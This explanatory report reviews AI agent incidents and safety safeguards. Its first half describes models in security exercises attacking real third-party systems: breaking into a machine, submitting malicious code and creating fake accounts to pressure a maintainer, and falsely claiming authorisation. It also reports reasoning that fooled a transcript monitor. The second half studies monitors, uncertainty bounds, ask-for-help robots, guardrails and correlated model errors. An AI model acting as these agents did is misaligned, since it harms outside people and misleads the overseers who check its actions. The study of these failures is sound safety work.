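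Other replays used the same model but changed the text. In the table, "went on" means that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise, that the research model did not back away within ten actions, or that Opus 4.7 made any contact with the real company's site.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Replays in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| | Added signs that the systems were real | about 45% |
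| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| | Details altered to make the company look fictitious | 100% |
| | Reasoning made to begin by stating that the target was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | Added record of a long-established business | 67% |
| | Added notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| | Added note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

A confident error causes harm only if the agent would have acted differently without it. The research model comes closest to meeting this condition, because it always stopped when its own reasoning began with the correct belief. But its original decision to stop looks lucky, because in the replays, which started from the moment it had originally recognised the company, it backed away only 5.5% of the time.

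Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without the added signs and 88% with them, but it acted just as often. Since its actions did not change with its stated belief, that belief probably did not drive them. It abandoned the original plan only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

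Opus 4.7 correctly believed that the company was real, but it held a false belief about whether it had permission. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask whether the model was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that it had no authorisation. Without the interruption, it raised the question in only 1.5% of replays. The July comparison sorted the models by whether they recognised a real system, so it missed the judgement about permission on which this model's actions depended.

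### How confident the models were

Unlike the vehicle cases, these incidents include confidence figures, though Anthropic obtained them by asking questions afterwards. At one point it asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and the model answered 5%. If attacking a real system does 20 times as much harm as succeeding in the exercise does good, a 5% chance is already slightly too high to justify going ahead. When asked why it was proceeding, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% and continued.

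Opus 4.7 once put the chance that it was authorised at 95%. But when asked to divide its probability among three descriptions of the system, it gave an average of 25% to the possibility that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Nobody asked it this question during the run. An agent that used the 25% figure to decide would have had good reason to stop.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm less often as it went on. Soon after it decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and later to almost zero, then rose to about 40% after the software replaced the earlier text with a summary for the second time. This suggests that the model's own accumulated text helped sustain the belief, much as an imitating agent's earlier mistakes lead it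 into further ones.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run, one at a time, and the copies correctly judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap reflects how the test was set up, because the copies did not see the false prompt and had to judge every output, whereas the original model could leave the question unaddressed. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the real internet was too unfamiliar for the model to recognise.

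Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in Mythos 5's internal activity. For 19% of the 234 actions where the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, its internal activity contained some signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool that translates internal activity into text can make things up.

The written reasoning also misled a program that searches transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The program flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, but about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its situation can repeat the agent's mistake.

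### A fourth incident

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a run from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so the task was impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the exercise, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. It then found a third party's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke into it.

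This model never described its environment as simulated, although the prompt had. About 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that the machine might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise. The broken command matters more than the rarity of these doubts, because an agent trying to stop had no fallback action. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction allowing it to end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target.

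### An attack without the faulty connection

One of AISI's own tests helps to separate the two explanations. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 another capture-the-flag exercise, this time with deliberate internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed and did no harm.

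Nobody had left this connection open by mistake, but the model again reasoned that the people it was dealing with were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of the exercise, the model often reached this conclusion on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, the model began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

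The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) adds that the model's unsound arguments always supported the conclusion that a target was simulated. AISI sees this as a sign of motivated reasoning. This pattern alone is not decisive, because a model trained mostly in simulations would err in the same direction even if the task gave it no incentive to. The attacks that continued after the model had acknowledged the harm are stronger evidence, since a mistake about the setting cannot explain them.

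Distributional shift therefore explains at most part of these incidents. It is a plausible source of the argument from the date and of a general readiness to suspect a simulation. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for what caused the biased reasoning and found no single cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused this by saying that the setting was simulated. The setting was in fact simulated in those episodes, and the behaviour became less common as training went on.

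METR agreed in September to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff. It has since published other work on Anthropic, including a 5 November report on the company's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes that report as separate from the investigation. The detailed evidence on the four incidents still comes from Anthropic, which made the models.

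Newer models do better in tests modelled on the incidents. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further improvement in a different test, where a model could usually succeed only by leaving a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

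## Trials of safeguards

Researchers can test a safeguard by running the same agent with and without it, then measuring how many harmful acts and how much useful work it prevented. Both measurements are necessary, because a safeguard could prevent every harmful act by stopping the agent from acting at all.

### Monitors that estimate uncertainty

Some robots use a world model, a learned program that predicts the result of each possible action. A safety filter uses those predictions to decide when an action looks dangerous and hand control to a backup policy. If the world model is wrong, the filter may allow a dangerous action. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained the car's world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training.

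One of the tested filters triggers a backup when predictions within an ensemble disagree too much. In the slippery zone, the predictions were wrong but agreed with each other. Disagreement was no higher there than outside the zone, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. This small demonstration includes every step of the claim at issue: a known shift, a false prediction, a recorded signal of confidence, and a collision that occurred because nothing triggered the backup.

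Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. When the car entered the zone, the mismatch rose sharply. The filter then checked a wider range of states around its next prediction, evaluated the proposed action against the worst of them, and steered the car away in time.

This kind of monitor can react only after at least one prediction has failed, so the first error must be survivable. It also detects only errors that produce a mismatch, just as a power grid's state estimator can miss a scaling error that affects every meter equally.

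In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers changed the timing of the model's predictions or delayed its images, the arm had the fewest accidents with the ensemble filter, but that filter raised so many alarms that the arm often stalled and left the task unfinished. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the arm finished the task most often and had far fewer accidents than with the two remaining filters, though it finished less often than it did without the changes.

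They then replayed recordings on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing filter. The ensemble did well when the tomato was jerked out of the pan, so it can detect some shifts. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but was still fast enough for the robot.

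Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tried to get a useful uncertainty estimate from a single network. Their monitor estimates the risk that an action will lead to a safety violation and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is high or the evidence is thin, a recovery policy takes over. They tested the monitor on recorded attempts at three robot tasks, under familiar conditions and with changes such as new cable layouts or distracting objects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe attempts that the monitor flags and the share of safe attempts that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.50.

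| Task | Balanced accuracy, familiar | Balanced accuracy, shifted | Unsafe attempts flagged, shifted | False alarms, shifted | Ensemble's balanced accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 0.93 | 0.80 | 73% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Fitting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 48% | 17% | 0.59 |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 57% | 9% | 0.64 |

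SEVI beat the ensemble on every task, but under distributional shift it still missed 27% to 52% of the unsafe attempts. In those cases the monitor estimated a low risk and treated the estimate as well supported.

An imperfect monitor can still prevent many accidents. In three-hour training sessions on the real robot, unsafe events averaged 56 with no recovery policy, and the trained robots then succeeded in 71% of attempts. When estimated risk alone triggered recovery, unsafe events averaged 32 and the success rate was 66%. When either risk or limited evidence triggered it, unsafe events averaged 15 and the success rate was 83%, so the full monitor reduced harm without reducing useful work. On the two simulated tasks, adding the evidence measure cut unsafe events by 34% and 14%. These counts come from training, when a robot's own exploration takes it into unfamiliar situations, not from the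 separate tests with changed layouts. Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee of safety.

### Error bounds from held-out data

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that works with any predictor, however poor. Suppose a car predicts where pedestrians will be in two seconds. Engineers test the predictor on 99 scenes it was not trained on and sort its errors from smallest to largest. The 90th is 0.8 metres. If the next scene comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than 0.8 metres, and the car can plan to stay an extra 0.8 metres away from each predicted position.

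With $K$ held-out errors and an accepted failure rate of $\delta$, the bound is the $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$-th smallest error. Less accurate predictors therefore have wider bounds.

The argument about ranking no longer holds under distributional shift. If a storm makes pedestrians run, the next error is likely to be among the largest, and 0.8 metres may cover only half the cases. The calculation doesn't show this because it uses only the old errors.

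Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, widen the bound to allow for a shift of limited size. One formula they review assumes that a share $\rho$ of scenes may change in any way, and that errors in the rest grow by at most $\varepsilon$. With 99 held-out errors, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the bound is the 96th smallest error plus $\varepsilon$, instead of the 90th smallest error. If the 96th error is 1.1 metres and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the bound grows from 0.8 to 1.3 metres. If $\rho$ reaches 10%, no finite bound can guarantee 90% coverage, because errors in all of those scenes could be arbitrarily large.

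A wide bound can leave a car with no path that counts as safe. To keep the bounds narrow, Rahaman and colleagues first adapt them to something the car can observe, in this case how fast other cars are moving sideways. A generative model produces artificial prediction errors typical of that speed, and the method then widens the bound only enough to cover the generative model's inaccuracy.

The test simulated a car in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and ten progressively different patterns of movement. When the car planned its whole route at the start, bounds based on the original data led to frequent safety violations, and adapted bounds without the extra widening still led to some. With the widening, the car stayed almost perfectly safe in all ten settings, and the bounds met their 90% target. Replanning at every step also reduced collisions, even when the bounds were too narrow,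 so fresh observations provided some of the protection. However, computing time rose from 42 milliseconds per step to as much as half a second.

The guarantee requires a known limit on the size of the shift, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge is impossible to set without prior knowledge. They estimate the limit from data collected in the new conditions, or from similar conditions seen before. This could work for busier traffic in a city, but not for a kind of event that has never happened there. The guarantee also assumes that the planner finds an acceptable path at every step.

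Cao and Bansal's filter instead uses adaptive conformal inference, which widens the bound during operation after each error that exceeds it and narrows it slowly otherwise. This needs no assumption about the shift, but it controls only how often errors exceed the bound on average over time. With their settings and no upper limit on the bound, the share of steps with an error outside the bound is guaranteed to be within $17/T$ of 20% after $T$ steps. After 100 steps, or about seven seconds on their real robot, that share could be anywhere from 3% to 37%, and those errors could all come in the second before a collision.

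### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and assigns a probability to each. The robot keeps every step whose probability is above a threshold, acts if only one remains, and otherwise asks.

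Ren and colleagues set the threshold using 400 scenarios with known answers. If the threshold were 25%, a model that gave 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one would keep both options, so the robot would ask a person which to use. They prove that the robot will complete a chosen share of tasks, as long as new scenarios resemble the 400 and people answer correctly. Their method needed 10–24% less help than the alternatives they tested.

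Having a robot ask for help when more than one option remains handles ambiguity well, because ambiguity usually spreads probability across several options. A confident error concentrates it on a wrong one. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model might give 97% to the metal bowl, leaving no other option, and the robot would start the microwave without asking. Even when a system does ask, the human answer can be wrong, as it was when a Waymo car asked about a school bus in Austin.

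Robots can also ask for help too often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) explains that when a model's probabilities are poor, conformal prediction compensates by keeping more options, so the robot asks for help it does not need. The paper's method reduced the number of requests by estimating what the user wants separately from how well each action would serve that goal. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking based on whether the robot completes whole tasks, because a small mistake at one step can affect every later step.

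Models that turn images directly into movements have no short list of options to compare. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small classifier that uses changes in the uncertainty of such a model's output to decide when to request help. The classifier requested help at 47% of steps in failed attempts and 4.7% in successful ones, compared with 12% and 3.1% for a conformal threshold on a single uncertainty score. This improvement required an expert to label every step of the training attempts. A version trained only on whether each attempt succeeded requested help at 10.5% of steps in failed attempts. The figures record when the classifier would have asked for help and don't measure how many failures a person's help would have prevented.

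Such detectors may also need new thresholds in new surroundings. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that developers generally calibrate the detectors under the original conditions, and studies whether training on deliberately altered examples makes them more robust.

### Predicting the consequences of an agent's actions

Language-model agents can use a similar safeguard. Before the agent acts, a second call to a language model predicts the action's outcome and whether it will break a safety rule. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could request them, and agents whose actions had to pass a prediction-based check. The table shows scores out of 100 on office-style tasks with restricted tools and data.

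| Model | Safety, none | Safety, optional | Safety, required | Completion, none | Completion, optional | Completion, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

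The required check raised every model's safety score on these tasks by 3 to 10 points. It used over six times as much text processing and noticeably lowered task completion for two models. Optional predictions had little consistent effect.

Results on simulated household tasks were mixed. With the required check, the share of attempts that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM. It changed by less than two points for the other two models. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since GPT-5.6 Terra scored 5.5 points lower when it had the option to request predictions than when it did not, even though it never requested one.

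Zhao and colleagues looked for the reasons in the predictions and in how the agents used them. They tested seven models as predictors on recorded tasks. Several detected far fewer of the risky actions when they had to predict more than one step ahead, even though their overall accuracy held steady. Accuracy can stay high when a predictor misses risky actions because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95% accurate.

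To test whether agents used the content of the predictions, the researchers altered what the required check told Qwen3.5-27B.

| Feedback from the check | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result of trying the action in an isolated copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversing the predictions gave the highest safety score, but the agent completed almost nothing and so had few opportunities to break a rule. The safety score alone would have made a useless safeguard look like the best one. The result with unrelated text is weaker evidence that agents ignore predictions, because the check still used the original risk judgement to block actions and only the explanation was meaningless.

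Trying each action in an isolated copy of the environment showed its actual immediate effect but did not improve safety over ordinary predictions. A harmless action can lead to a violation several steps later. Agents also sometimes stopped checking because a forecast was favourable. In one recorded case, an agent published after a forecast of zero risk without verifying anything further. When the agents could choose whether to request predictions, at most 20% of the relevant cases changed from an unsafe action to a safe one. The experiments did not vary how familiar the tasks were, so these weaknesses do not depend on distributional shift.

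### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm in 5% of the safe ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} = 0.019,$$

or about 2%. In 100,000 situations, the monitor raises 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are real. It misses five dangers.

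If each alarm takes a person 30 seconds to check, they spend 42 hours finding the 95 real dangers. There is a 39% chance that their first 50 alarms are all false. A person who dismissed every alarm would be right 98% of the time, so their experience gives them little reason to look closely. If they eventually check only half the alarms, the monitor and the person together stop about 47 dangers instead of 95, even though the monitor works as well as before.

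On the USB task under shift, SEVI flagged 57% of unsafe attempts and 9% of safe ones. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common unsafe attempts are. It would be 61% if one attempt in five were unsafe, as might happen early in a robot's training, but only 0.6% if one in 1,000 were.

Developers can make alarms more credible by requiring stronger evidence to trigger them. A monitor that catches 60% of dangers with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be right in 38% of its alarms, but it would miss the other 40% of dangers. NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off in its visibility monitor.

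False alarms matter less when the response is automatic and causes little harm or delay. If the agent pauses at each alarm, and pausing always prevents the accident, the original monitor causes about 54 pauses for every accident it prevents. It is then worth using if an accident is more than 54 times as bad as a pause. A warehouse robot could easily meet that condition, but a car on a motorway might not.

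Another option is to check each alarm with a second monitor before calling a person. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 340 of the 5,090 alarms remain, and 90 of those are real, which raises the share of real alarms from 2% to 27%. But if the two monitors always make the same errors, the second one removes no false alarms.

### Whether a second model is an independent check

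Studies suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, across more than 350 models. On one set of tests they did so about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a later study of models that review each other's work. If each question had four options and models picked wrong answers at random, the figure would be 33%. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate.

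*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities rose, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions did not explain much of the trend. This is a problem for developers who rely on one strong model to supervise another, because the two models increasingly share the errors that remain.

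*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, combining their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, rather than the 42% expected if their errors were independent.

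*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities. Combining their estimates did not reduce the average bias, which would have shrunk almost fourfold if the models' biases had been independent. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this result.

A different model is still usually a better check than another run of the same one. In the estimation study, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model, compared with 0.59 between answers from different models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found that two reviews by the same model overlapped in 52% of the problems they reported, while reviews by different models overlapped in 37–46%. The lower overlap may mean that the second model finds real defects the first missed, but it could also reflect extra false alarms.

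These studies used questions, estimates and reviews, not an agent's reading of its surroundings, and none compared shared errors before and after a controlled shift. But they show that developers should measure how often a second model catches the first one's mistakes before counting the second model as a separate layer of protection.

### Checks that do not rely on the model's judgement

A restricted operating domain keeps an agent away from dangers it might not recognise. The reliability of the restriction depends on how the system detects the limits. When Waymo took its cars off freeways in 2026, a car needed only a map and its position to comply. A rule against entering construction zones would have required the cars to recognise those zones, which they had failed to do. The freeway restriction was more reliable, but it ruled out trips the cars would have completed safely.

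Fixed physical limits restrict what the agent can do in one step. In the earlier grid example, an action gains 1 unit if the region is short of power and loses 20 if it is not. Suppose a cap on each transfer reduces the gain to 0.4 and the loss to 1, because small overloads do much less damage than large ones. When the agent is right 97% of the time, the cap lowers its average result from 0.37 to 0.36. When it is right only 70% of the time but still reports 97% confidence, the cap reduces the average loss from 5.3 to 0.02. The cap works even if the change goes undetected. Small transfers can still add up to a large overload unless their total is also limited.

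A fixed check can still fail if it gets its information from the faulty component. The simulation check on learned grid controllers, for example, needs its own measurements to catch a misjudgement of the grid's state.

Different types of sensors can provide independent readings. Radar is unaffected by the sun glare that blinds a camera, whereas a second camera of the same type would add little protection. However, the system must then choose which reading to use when the sensors disagree. If a learned model makes that choice, it may reject the correct reading as a fault in unfamiliar conditions.

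The main objection to fixed checks is that engineers can write them only for dangers they foresee. A cap on transfers would not help a hospital that loses power because an agent wrongly believes the hospital has enough. A learned monitor may react to an unfamiliar situation that no rule covers, as the ensemble did when the tomato was jerked from the dustpan. People can also make mistakes when they set up restrictions. Anthropic's security exercises had internet access when they were supposed to have none.

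The objection is strongest against checks that look for particular causes, such as obstacles on a known list. Checks on physical effects can respond to causes that nobody listed. Engineers designing the wheel-speed check that stopped the Cruise car had to anticipate only that a spinning wheel meant something was wrong. However, the check acted only after the dragging had begun.
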